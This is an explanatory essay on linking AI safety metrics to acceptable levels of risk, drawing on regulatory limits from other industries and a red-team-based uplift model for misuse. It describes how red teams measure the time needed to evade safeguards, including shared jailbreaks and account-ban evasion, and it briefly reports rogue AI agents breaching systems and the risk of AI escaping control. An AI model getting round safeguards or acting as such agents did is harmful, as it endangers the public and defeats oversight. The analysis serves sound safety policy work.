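# How AI safety metrics are linked to acceptable levels of risk

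## Safety metrics, risk and the missing link between them

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. In much of this work, researchers build a technique, test it on a model and report a number for how well it worked. This number is a safety metric.

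The attack success rate is the share of attempts to defeat a model's protections that succeed in a specified test. Explained variance is used in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. It is the share of the variation in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) that an interpretability tool reproduces. Gap recovered is used in experiments where a weak supervisor, such as a smaller model, trains a stronger one. It is the share of the gap between the supervisor's performance and the strong model's best performance that this training closes.

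Such numbers work well for ranking techniques, but they don't show how good a result has to be. If a developer cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 2%, somebody still has to decide whether 2% is low enough to release the model. The value that would be good enough for a stated deployment is the target value, and almost no safety metric has one that people agree on. The UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, asks which metrics evaluators should use for a model's protections and what thresholds they can set on those metrics for a given level of risk. Answering that first requires a definition of risk.

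### Risk and the vocabulary around it

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the standard risk-management definition of risk, which combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an epidemic is therefore a much greater risk than a one-in-a-thousand chance of a stolen password. For European railways, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) similarly defines risk as the frequency of harmful accidents and incidents together with the severity of the harm. It defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". An engineer can estimate frequency and severity, but somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone can say whether a railway is safe. An attack success rate is not an estimate of the frequency or severity of harm, and it does not establish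 how much risk is acceptable.

A threat model describes who could cause which harm, by what steps and with what resources. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses a threat model built around a novice, defined as a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. It counts something as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. A government weapons programme would call for a different threat model and, very likely, different protections.

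Those protections, called safeguards, make it harder to get harmful help or harmful action from a model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening questions and answers with classifiers, and banning suspicious accounts. Developers test safeguards with a red team, people or programs that try to defeat them.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the AI system. An attacker who could have found the same instructions in a library gets little uplift, however freely the model answers. The system's marginal risk is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm without it.

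A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) allows for two types of safety case against misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or assume the model has it and argue from red-team results that the safeguards are sufficient. To make the second argument, the developer needs a target value.

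### What a lock rating leaves out

Bicycle lock ratings have the same problem on a small scale. Sold Secure, a British testing company, attacks locks with tools such as picks, drills, cutters, levers and angle grinders, then grades them Bronze, Silver, Gold or Diamond based on the tools used and how long the locks hold out. BikeRadar's *Sold Secure bike lock ratings explained* associates the Gold grade with attacks of around five minutes.

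Whether a five-minute lock is good enough depends on the bicycle, the likely thieves and the owner. Suppose one owner leaves a €200 bicycle outside a busy café, where somebody with poor tools tries to take it once every two years and the lock fails in one attempt out of ten. The expected loss is €10 a year (0.5 × 0.1 × €200). Another owner leaves a €4,000 bicycle at a railway station every night, where a thief with an angle grinder and time to spare tries to take it once a year and the lock fails half the time. The expected loss is then €2,000 a year, two hundred times as much, although the lock and its rating are the same. A wealthy collector might accept that loss, but a courier who needs the bicycle on Monday morning could not.

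As BikeRadar points out, Sold Secure cannot assess where the owner leaves the bicycle, how easily a thief can get tools to the lock, or what the owner has locked the bicycle to. Insurers therefore have to decide which rating is enough. The bicycle insurer Bikmo requires a Bronze lock for a bicycle worth up to €300, a Silver one up to €1,700 and a Gold one above that, and an owner with the wrong lock loses the cover. These are target values in the full sense, because each ties a level of a metric to a stake and sets a consequence for falling short. Bikmo does not explain how it chose the bands, but an insurer can at least check its bands against its claims. Nobody has claims data for AI-assisted catastrophes. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the lack of historical data as one reason why limits on risk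 are much harder to set for advanced AI than for aviation.

### From a metric to an acceptable harm

For an AI system, the reasoning that got from five minutes to €2,000 and then to a decision has four steps:

1. The metric, that is, what the test measured.
2. The chance that the safeguard or technique fails in use, over the whole life of the deployment.
3. The chance and the size of the harm that follows.
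4. A limit on how much harm, at what probability, is acceptable.

Even converting a safety metric into a probability of failure is difficult. If each attack attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of failure over a campaign can be much higher, because an attacker can try again. The chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards at some point in a campaign is called the breach probability. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn and developers patch holes, so the true probability could be higher or lower.

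Explained variance and gap recovered are even harder to link to risk, because it isn't obvious what event would count as a failure. For an interpretability tool, a failure might be a researcher inspecting a model and overlooking a harmful tendency. A tool that reproduces 90% of the variation in activations could miss the tendency if it lies in the remaining 10%, while a tool that reproduces 60% could reveal it.

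Calculating expected harm from a model's failures takes simple arithmetic, but the inputs are hard to estimate. For each route of attack, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, multiply the expected number of attempts a year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm from each success. They then subtract the same product for a world without the AI system. They also multiply by a factor for how the developer releases the model, so the same model gets a lower figure if only vetted users can access it than if it has a public interface, and possibly a higher one if anyone can download it.

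Clymer and colleagues work through the whole chain from safety metric to acceptable risk for one hypothetical developer. Like the lock testers, they measure protection largely by the time it takes to defeat it. Each member of a red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading the safeguards. The developer then estimates how likely a novice is to succeed after a given amount of effort without the assistant, how much an assistant without safeguards would reduce that effort, and how much of that reduction the safeguards undo. Combined with a guess at how long novices will keep trying, these estimates give the expected harm with and without the assistant. The difference must stay below a threshold, T. Clymer and colleagues let the developer set T and choose whether to measure harm in deaths or dollars.

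Some cases don't need the full calculation. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that if evading the safeguards takes a novice longer than the model's answers would save, experts can see without a risk model that the safeguards are working. For less clear-cut results, the link from tests to harm is weak. Shah and colleagues say red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but concede that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

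### Three thresholds that are easy to confuse

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "threshold", which people in AI policy use for quite different things. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, keep them apart under names borrowed from other industries: risk tolerance, key risk indicator and key control indicator. In plainer terms:

| Term | What it fixes | Example |
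|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and size of harm that people will accept | At most a 10% chance a year that a language model helps somebody to damage critical infrastructure (an illustration from Campos and colleagues) |
| Capability threshold | The level of model ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards | A score of 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skill (also their illustration) |
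| Target value | The value of a safety metric that would count as sufficient for a stated deployment | An attack success rate below some figure, which somebody has yet to name |

Campos and colleagues argue that a risk threshold and a capability threshold together determine the minimum performance of the safeguards, and that in general any two of these quantities fix the third. If models become more capable while the accepted risk stays the same, the safeguards have to improve. In their fictional example, a model that reaches 60% on Cybench needs a particular grade of security against theft to keep the yearly chance of a very costly cyberattack under a limit. A security grade isn't a research metric. The metrics they suggest are a score on a benchmark of jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and the percentage of a neural network's components that researchers can faithfully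 reverse-engineer. They give no target value for either.

The names given to thresholds have not helped to link safety metrics to risk. Koessler and colleagues observe that OpenAI's 2023 safety policy used the term "risk thresholds" for levels of model capability. The Frontier Model Forum's brief describes thresholds for computing power, risk, capability and outcomes, but has no separate category for how well a safeguard must perform.

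Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because risk estimates are still so unreliable, and use risk thresholds to help choose the capability thresholds. This is sensible advice about when to add safeguards, but it leaves open how good the safeguards have to be. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* has a five-step procedure for evaluating safeguards, from stating what they must do to deciding whether the evidence is sufficient. One of its sample requirements is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. Taken literally, this requires an attack success rate of zero. If the requirement allows a higher rate, the procedure leaves the developer to decide what that rate should be.

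Most developers have not defined a risk tolerance either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A capability threshold alone leaves both the acceptable risk and the required safeguards undetermined. Campos and colleagues point out that when a company releases a model anyway, its choice of safeguards implicitly sets its risk tolerance, and outsiders mostly can't tell what that tolerance is.

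### Two ways to set a target value

One way to link a safety metric to risk is to start with an acceptable level of harm and work backwards. The owner of the €4,000 bicycle might decide to accept an expected loss of €100 a year. If a thief tries to steal it once a year, the lock can fail in at most one attempt out of forty, and the owner can look for a lock that meets that limit against an angle grinder. Anterola and colleagues reason similarly from expected harm for AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. The assumptions are explicit, so critics can challenge each one.

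The weakness of this method is that errors in the inputs multiply. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the estimate of harm is wrong by a factor of 27. Anterola and colleagues describe their own cyber inputs as illustrative, and they conclude that the evidence on biological risk is too limited to support a numerical estimate.

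The other way is to compare a system with what others already achieve, as railway engineers routinely do. The engineering guide *iESM Volume 2* (2022) gives separate guidance for risks that standards already cover, for comparison with a reference system, and for explicit estimation of the risk. Koessler and colleagues list a related rule, that a risk is acceptable if the operator uses the best available technology. Comparison is attractive because one only has to show that the new system does at least as well as the old one, without estimating the number of attackers or the cost of an epidemic.

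Showing that a new system is as safe as an existing one establishes that its risk is acceptable only if the existing system's risk is acceptable. The European Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", and a competitor's recently released model has no such record. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards collectively over time. Companies can fairly argue that if an equally capable model with worse safeguards is already on the market, withholding a better one prevents little harm. That may well be true for one company at one moment, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable, and if every company reasons this way, no company maintains a minimum standard.

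A developer can also combine the two methods. Clymer and colleagues want safeguards to reduce a dangerous model's risk to roughly that of a weaker model without safeguards, one whose capabilities fall under a lower risk level in the developer's own policy. The comparison sets the limit, but the developer still has to do the calculation from harm to find out whether the safeguards meet it. This only works if it was right to treat the weaker model as safe enough.

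## Limits on acceptable risk in other industries and in proposals for AI

Regulators in several industries have already had to decide how safe is safe enough, and some have written the answer down as a number. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year (a year of one plant's operation) and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Koessler and colleagues collected these limits, along with several for accidents that kill many people at once:

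| Field | Event | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| UK nuclear power | The death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 10 people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| Dutch nuclear power | An accident that kills 1,000 people | 1 in a billion a year |
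| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year, acceptable at 1 in a million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

The unit of a risk limit affects how strict it sounds and which harms it covers. At the permitted rate of one in a billion per flight hour, an airliner that flies 60,000 hours before it retires has about a 1-in-17,000 chance of a catastrophic failure during its life, which sounds much less strict. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might suit the business cycle, but they note that a group developing a biological weapon may need several years, so a yearly limit would leave that harm out.

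A limit also depends on how many hazards it covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is close to the sum of the old limits. Likewise, an AI developer with separate limits for cyberattacks on hospitals and on power grids would need to make each one stricter than a single limit for all cyberattacks to allow the same total risk.

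The Dutch limits come from a formula that treats one large accident as worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people in total. If the number of deaths rises tenfold, the permitted probability falls a hundredfold. An accident that kills 1,000 people may therefore contribute only a hundredth as many expected deaths a year as one that kills 10. A plain limit on expected deaths would count one attack that killed 1,000 people the same as 1,000 attacks that each killed one.

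### How regulators justified their numbers

Some regulators started from the risks people already take. In its 1992 work on nuclear power stations, the UK Health and Safety Executive looked at the risk people accept in everyday activities such as driving. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity.

These comparisons assume that people who accept a risk in one setting would accept the same risk in another. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while people who live beside a reactor bear more of its risk than people who live far away and get the same electricity. The mismatch between who bears the risk and who chooses it or benefits from it is worse for AI, because the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack might never have used a model.

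Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues found that many use the same limit for an individual's risk of death, one in a million per year. This limit looks better established than it is, because copies of it aren't independent evidence that it is right. Limits for accidents that kill many people vary much more. The probability that regulators accept for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a factor of 100,000.

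Few regulators have weighed costs against benefits systematically. The main exception is shipping, where regulators worked out how much benefit to society is needed to justify the risk of one death. They took the ratio from aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and measured the benefit by company revenue. Koessler and colleagues think a cost-benefit analysis may be necessary for AI because its potential benefits may be unmatched in other industries. They doubt that revenue would be a suitable measure, since it may not reflect basic scientific advances.

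Cost also matters for risks between the two British nuclear numbers, where the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For example, an operator may run a plant that exposes a neighbour to a 1-in-100,000 chance of death a year, but must keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics call the rule vague and say it stifles innovation. For AI, it would keep pressure on developers who are already under the upper limit to reduce risk further. But it would require an upper limit and estimates of how much harm each extra safeguard prevents.

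### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The commitment let them define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, without specifying a probability of harm, and companies have mostly done so. Koessler and colleagues object that it is unclear whether capability thresholds chosen this way keep risk acceptable.

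Under one proposal for AI, a regulator, or a company if no regulator does so, first sets a risk threshold, such as a maximum increase in the probability that criminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage. The company then uses a threat model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed this threshold without safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold. The company also works out which safeguards would bring the risk back down, and these are required for any model above the capability threshold.

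From then on the company mainly tests for capability, but Koessler and colleagues would also let the risk threshold influence release decisions directly. If a risk estimate exceeds the threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests. Koessler and colleagues don't want the threshold to settle any decision by itself while the estimates are poor. A company could keep a capability threshold that is too loose by its own estimates if it has good reason to distrust them or if the capability brings large benefits. That exception makes sense in principle, but it is broad enough to let a company keep almost any capability threshold it likes.

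The main argument for a risk threshold is that it is defined by harm itself, while capability is only an imperfect sign of harm. The damage a capable model does also depends on how many attackers there are, whether they can access it, and how well society has prepared. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies that set capability thresholds have mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm is, which can make the thresholds stricter than necessary.

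A common unit also helps a company see when it is spending most of its safety budget on a smaller risk, for example if it measures both its cyber risks and its biological risks in expected deaths. Koessler and colleagues concede that a company could get this benefit from the estimates alone, without any threshold. But a threshold adds a commitment, because a company that has set its limit in advance can't look at an estimate afterwards and decide that this level of risk is acceptable.

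Koessler and colleagues accept that a fixed limit gives companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates, and that the uncertainty in the estimates makes this easy. They suggest bringing in outside assessors and dividing the estimate among several people, so that one estimates the risk that an attacker acquires a pathogen, another the risk that the attacker releases it, and so on. A regulator may also have to make its own estimates. Regulators who mandate a limit on risk don't have to prescribe particular safeguards, but they do have to check each company's reasoning case by case.

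The main argument against such limits is that the risk estimates are unreliable. Besides the shortage of past incidents, Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about the attackers. The problem predates AI, and Koessler and colleagues cite Chauncey Starr's work from 1969 and the book *Acceptable Risk* by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues on the uncertainty of risk estimates in general.

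More data is now available on cyberattacks. The introduction to the Harvard Gazette's interview with the computer scientist Stephen Casper, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that rogue agents from four AI companies breached hundreds of corporate and government systems in 2026. Koessler and colleagues wanted companies and regulators to collect data on small incidents like these. Casper says no major biological or chemical incident has happened so far, so the estimates remain weakest for some of the worst harms.

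Another objection is that AI, like electricity, has too many uses for its makers to answer for all the consequences. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts deal with the same problem whenever they decide how far responsibility for an accident extends. A regulator could, for example, count harm that criminals do with a model but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to it.

### Thresholds that leave out the probability

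In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, the Berkeley researchers Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) respond to the same uncertainty more cautiously, asking for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to a malicious user than sources such as technical manuals and the scientific literature. A merely detectable increase isn't enough, because they don't want to discourage developers from running sensitive tests.

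Raman and colleagues also want a margin of safety. For models that anyone can download, they suggest a threshold halfway to a human expert's ability. When a developer measures uplift in an experiment, one option they give is to require that the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average, stay below the threshold. They recognize that such rules will catch some harmless models. A model that teaches novices about weapons may pose a tolerable risk if the novices can't get the materials, but without reliable estimates, Raman and colleagues would still count it as over the threshold. Koessler and colleagues warn about this strictness. The better policy depends on how much is lost when a developer wrongly withholds a model, compared with the harm when it wrongly releases one.

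Raman and colleagues say that some thresholds should ignore a model's safeguards, because in early 2025 people could trivially get around virtually all of them. Under this advice, a model whose abilities had crossed such a threshold would be unacceptable however low its attack success rate. The advice now fits models hosted by their developers less well. Casper says in the Harvard Gazette that developers who use every available layer of protection can make these models very, though not perfectly, secure against misuse. He thinks that models anyone can download are still much harder to protect.

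Raman and colleagues recognise that their thresholds would be better with probabilities attached, and they give examples of how these could look. In one, AI systems speed up machine-learning research by y%, with a z% increase in the likelihood that people lose control of them. The example is a template, with y and z left for regulators and developers to fill in.

Some laws on advanced AI contain numbers, but these define how severe an event must be to count as critical, not how likely it may be before a company has to hold back a model. A risk threshold needs both. Casper and his co-authors define a major AI-enabled terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper says they took these figures from the definitions of a "critical incident" or "critical risk" in certain laws. The Dutch nuclear formula covers both severity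 and probability, and it would allow an accident with 50 deaths a probability of 1 in 2.5 million a year.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to requiring an actual limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), developers must apply criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities, the model improves after testing, or people get around the safeguards. Developers who find the risk unacceptable must add safeguards, stop the release or recall the model, and those who go ahead must explain why in a report.

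The code lets the developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. It allows estimates in words, such as an "unlikely" event with a "high" impact, and its examples of numerical estimates are placeholders, "X-Y%" and "X-Y EUR damage". A developer could presumably meet the duty by rating a risk as moderate and declaring moderate risks acceptable. An outsider could then check that the developer had followed its own rule, but could not tell how many deaths or how much damage the rule allows.

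Ziosi and colleagues list the link between acceptance criteria and harm as an open problem. They found that some companies treat a capability threshold as a reason to stop and others as a trigger for extra safeguards. They also found that companies often leave out the safety margin. They add that safeguards are hard to calibrate when a company has no particular accident in mind. Nobody has settled how to add up different kinds of risk, or whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

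### Limits on the total and limits on the increase

A limit can apply to total risk (also called absolute risk) or to marginal risk, the part that an AI system adds. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. This seems fair to developers, since total cybercrime might exceed any strict limit whatever one company did. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes human control, there was no earlier risk to subtract, so marginal and total risk are the same. Koessler and colleagues add that the increase should be an absolute number, not a percentage, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths would kill far more people than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

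The main problem with marginal risk is the choice of baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found developers comparing their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model, and competitors' models. If the baseline moves with each release, small increases add up. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000 a year, and each new model may raise it by up to a tenth of its current level. The chance could reach about 2.6 in 1,000 after 10 releases and nearly 11 in 1,000 after 25, without any developer breaking the rule. If the baseline stayed at 1 in 1,000, a first release that raised the chance by a tenth would use up the whole allowance.

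Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which the total risk rises across the industry without anyone noticing. Raman and colleagues are especially worried about models that anyone can download. A company can withdraw a model it hosts but not one that people have already copied, so a single careless release permanently raises the baseline. Koessler and colleagues warn that comparison with competitors can weaken standards even before the competitors release anything, if each company includes models it expects the others to release.

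Marginal limits can work in other industries. European transport regulators use a principle known by its French initials, GAMAB, under which a new system may bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Because the principle allows no increase, accepted risk can only stay level or fall. A rule for AI that allows small increases could let accepted risk keep rising unless the baseline is fixed, for instance at the risk from a person with a search engine and no AI model. Raman and colleagues compare models with internet searches largely for this reason, though they think comparisons with other models can also be informative.

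### What people say they would accept

Surveys suggest that many people want less risk than they think they are getting, but don't produce a usable limit. In a survey of 933 Australians reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026), 94% expected AI systems to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation. The psychologist Michael Noetel compares this with expert forecasts that imply current AI development is 4,000 times riskier than flying. That figure should be treated with caution because it compares a risk calculated from a long record of flights with one estimated from expert opinion.

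The 94% figure shows that people want a high standard, but not which standard they want. Aviation's limit is on failures per flight hour, a unit that doesn't apply to AI models. People might also answer differently if the extra safety meant giving something up, such as earlier access to a medical tool.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) surveyed American national security professionals, including former under secretaries in the US government and retired senior officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global leadership in AI. This is more informative than a general wish for safety because respondents weighed the risk against a specific benefit. But "at or above" combines people who think the risk is just tolerable with people who think it is already too high. The Future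 of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the survey.

*Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) bases a proposed safety threshold for self-driving cars on public opinion. It cites a survey in which half of the respondents would accept a crash rate below 5 in 10 million "per population", and proposes that cars could be ready for large-scale use once their makers have proved a rate below that figure. The unit is hard to compare with any of the limits above because it doesn't include a period of time or a distance driven. Basing the threshold on half of the respondents is also a choice, since the other half would still object to that rate.

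### Who should set the limit

This supports the objection that a limit on risk is a political choice that technical experts have no special right to make. Whoever sets one has to decide how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count, and how cautious to be when the evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues accept that these judgements are hard for one person to make and harder for a society to agree on. Raman and colleagues add that the acceptable level of risk may differ from place to place, because damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford might be catastrophic for a poor one.

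Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make this choice implicitly, as Campos and colleagues also observed. They are right that refusing to name a limit leaves the decision with the company, but this does not show that any particular number would be better than the company's unstated one. A poorly chosen limit could also let a company excuse risks that it would otherwise have had to justify.

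Who sets the limit matters to people outside the company, because they bear most of the harm when something goes wrong. This is why Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set it. In aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, the FAA rather than the manufacturers decides how often catastrophic accidents may happen. Raman and colleagues also say the decision can't be left to industry alone, and they cite a survey of AI experts in which between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Consultation would be a modest first step, but for one developer, Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that it had asked either the public or regulators what level of risk they consider acceptable.

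Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company that might accept, without saying so, a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by following a model's instructions. British regulators consider an individual's yearly risk of death from a nuclear plant unacceptable above the same figure, 1 in 10,000, and a biological weapon could kill thousands. If the company published its figure, a regulator could ask what period it covers and why it should be so high.

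## Deriving a required safeguard strength from a threat model

Suppose a regulator decides that novices who misuse a new AI assistant may cause at most one additional expected death a year. The developer must then work out how strong its safeguards need to be to stay under that limit. In April 2025, Shah and colleagues said that this link between a limit on harm and the safeguards it requires needed more research. A month later, Clymer and colleagues published their uplift model, a set of equations for calculating expected harm from a red team's results. A developer can also solve a simplified version of the model for the safeguard strength needed to stay under a given limit on harm.

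### What goes into the uplift model

The model compares a novice's chances with no assistant, with an unguarded one that answers every request, and with a guarded one. The calculation has seven inputs (the letters are a shorthand for the longer symbols in the paper):

- a, the number of attempts a year
- D, the damage per successful attempt, in deaths or dollars
- f(t), the share of novices who invest an amount of time t
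- N(t), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t with no assistant
- U(t), the same chance with an unguarded assistant
- Q, the number of harmful requests a day that a novice makes to an unguarded assistant
- E(r), the time it takes to evade the safeguards for r requests

The red team measures only E(r). Threat experts estimate everything else, and they can use tests of what the assistant can do without safeguards to help estimate U(t) and Q.

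### From evasion time to expected deaths

With G(t) for the chance of success with a guarded assistant, the equations are:

- Added harm = harm with the guarded assistant − harm with no assistant
- Harm with no assistant = a × D × ∫ N(t) f(t) dt
- Harm with the guarded assistant = a × D × ∫ G(t) f(t) dt
- G(r/Q + E(r)) = U(r/Q), for every number of requests r

Each integral averages the chance of success over the possible amounts of time, weighting each amount by the share of novices who invest it.

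The last equation accounts for the safeguards. A novice who needs r answers and makes Q requests a day would finish in r/Q days with an unguarded assistant. With a guarded one, the novice also spends time E(r) evading the safeguards, so it takes longer to reach the same chance of success. For example, if 60 requests take a month of work and evading the safeguards takes another two months, the novice needs three months to reach the chance of success that an unguarded assistant would give after one.

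The table below gives an example with invented numbers. Each month of useful work with the guarded assistant requires two further months of evasion, so one month with it is equivalent to ten days with an unguarded assistant, and twelve months to four. With either assistant, a novice has no chance of success at the first of these points and a 2.25% chance at the second.

| Time invested | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Success with unguarded assistant | Success with guarded assistant |
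|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 0.25% |
| 12 months | 10% | 0.7% | 5% | 2.25% |
| Average | | 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

With 100 attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per success, novices would kill an expected 100 people a year with no assistant, 1,100 with an unguarded one and 300 with a guarded one. The safeguards prevent 800 of the 1,000 deaths that the unguarded assistant would add, but the remaining 200 far exceed the regulator's limit of one.

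Safeguards that slow people down mostly stop the impatient ones. Novices who keep going for a year account for less than half of the expected deaths with the unguarded assistant, but three-quarters with the guarded one. The result therefore depends heavily on how many people would spend a year on such a project, and nobody has good data on that.

The paper's equation for the harm with no assistant contains what must be a misprint. Clymer and colleagues define a success curve for the case with no assistant, but the printed equation uses the unguarded assistant's curve instead, and the no-assistant curve appears in none of the equations. A developer who followed the printed version would subtract 1,100 deaths from 300 in the example and conclude that releasing the assistant saves 800 lives a year. The printed version could never give a positive answer, however weak the safeguards, because safeguards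 only slow a novice down compared with an unguarded assistant. Under the paper's definitions, the equation should use the no-assistant curve, N(t), as in the list above.

Even the corrected equations can give a negative answer. If the unguarded assistant would shorten a six-month project to three months, but evading the safeguards takes a year, a novice who insists on using the assistant does worse than one who never uses it. Real novices might give up on the assistant and carry on alone, so a cautious developer would use the higher of G(t) and N(t) at each point in time. This doesn't change the table, where the guarded assistant's figure is never the lower of the two.

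### Measuring the evasion time

To measure E(r), experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the stages of the attack in realistic proportions. If the real requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can use safer substitutes, provided it can show that the safeguards block both equally well. Red-team members may reword the requests, split them up and start with the easiest. A real novice needs the answers in a particular order, so this freedom makes the safeguards look somewhat weaker than they are, which is the safer error. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded assistant's answer).

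Account bans would interrupt this test, so Clymer and colleagues measure their effect separately. In the main test, a red-team member who would have lost an account keeps it but has extra time added to their score. A separate team determines how much time to add by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks. Experts then adjust for illegal methods the developer can't ask a red team to try, which presumably include buying a stolen identity.

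The red team also has to be motivated to defeat the safeguards. Clymer and colleagues propose paying members who succeed, dropping those who do much worse than the rest, and excluding anyone with shares in the company. Shah and colleagues add that a real attacker may put in far more effort than a red team can, and suggest compensating by telling the team exactly how the safeguards work or loosening the safeguards during the test.

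Evasion times can differ greatly between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. In the invented example, a fortyfold increase would raise the evasion time per month of work from two months to 80. A novice who gave up after a year would have done less than five days of useful work, and the assistant would add no deaths.

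That only holds if each novice has to find a way past the safeguards alone. A novice who copies a working jailbreak from a website skips most of the evasion. Clymer and colleagues account for this by letting the red team search social media and black markets too. Their hypothetical developer also pays for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on the black market when a novice could afford them.

### The six assumptions

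Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the equations:

1. A novice needs at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and novices start them evenly through the year.
3. Attempts are independent of one another.
4. The assistant affects the risk only through the time that an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded assistant, and simply spend more time evading safeguards.
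6. Novices make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

They admit that some of these are false, but say that a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning that any error overstates the risk. This is easy for the daily number of requests, because the developer can pick the highest number that could be useful at any stage of the project.

The expected number of successes is the number of attempts times the average chance of success, whether or not the attempts are independent. But a shared jailbreak may let many novices succeed in the same year. This clustering matters for a limit like the Dutch nuclear one, but not for a limit on expected deaths.

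The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is harder to defend. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models lone attackers who try to start an epidemic, and reasons that more people will try if they know that AI greatly improves their chances. For people with a science or engineering degree, he doubles the share who would try each year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

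Suppose that, in the invented example, the assistant's reputation draws in another 100 novices a year. All of them fail to get past the safeguards and carry on without help, at the 0.1% success rate. They would still kill an expected 100 people a year, so the developer would exceed its limit a hundredfold even with perfect safeguards. Raising a doesn't capture this, because the equations use the same a to calculate harm with and without the assistant. A developer would need a separate number of attempts for each case.

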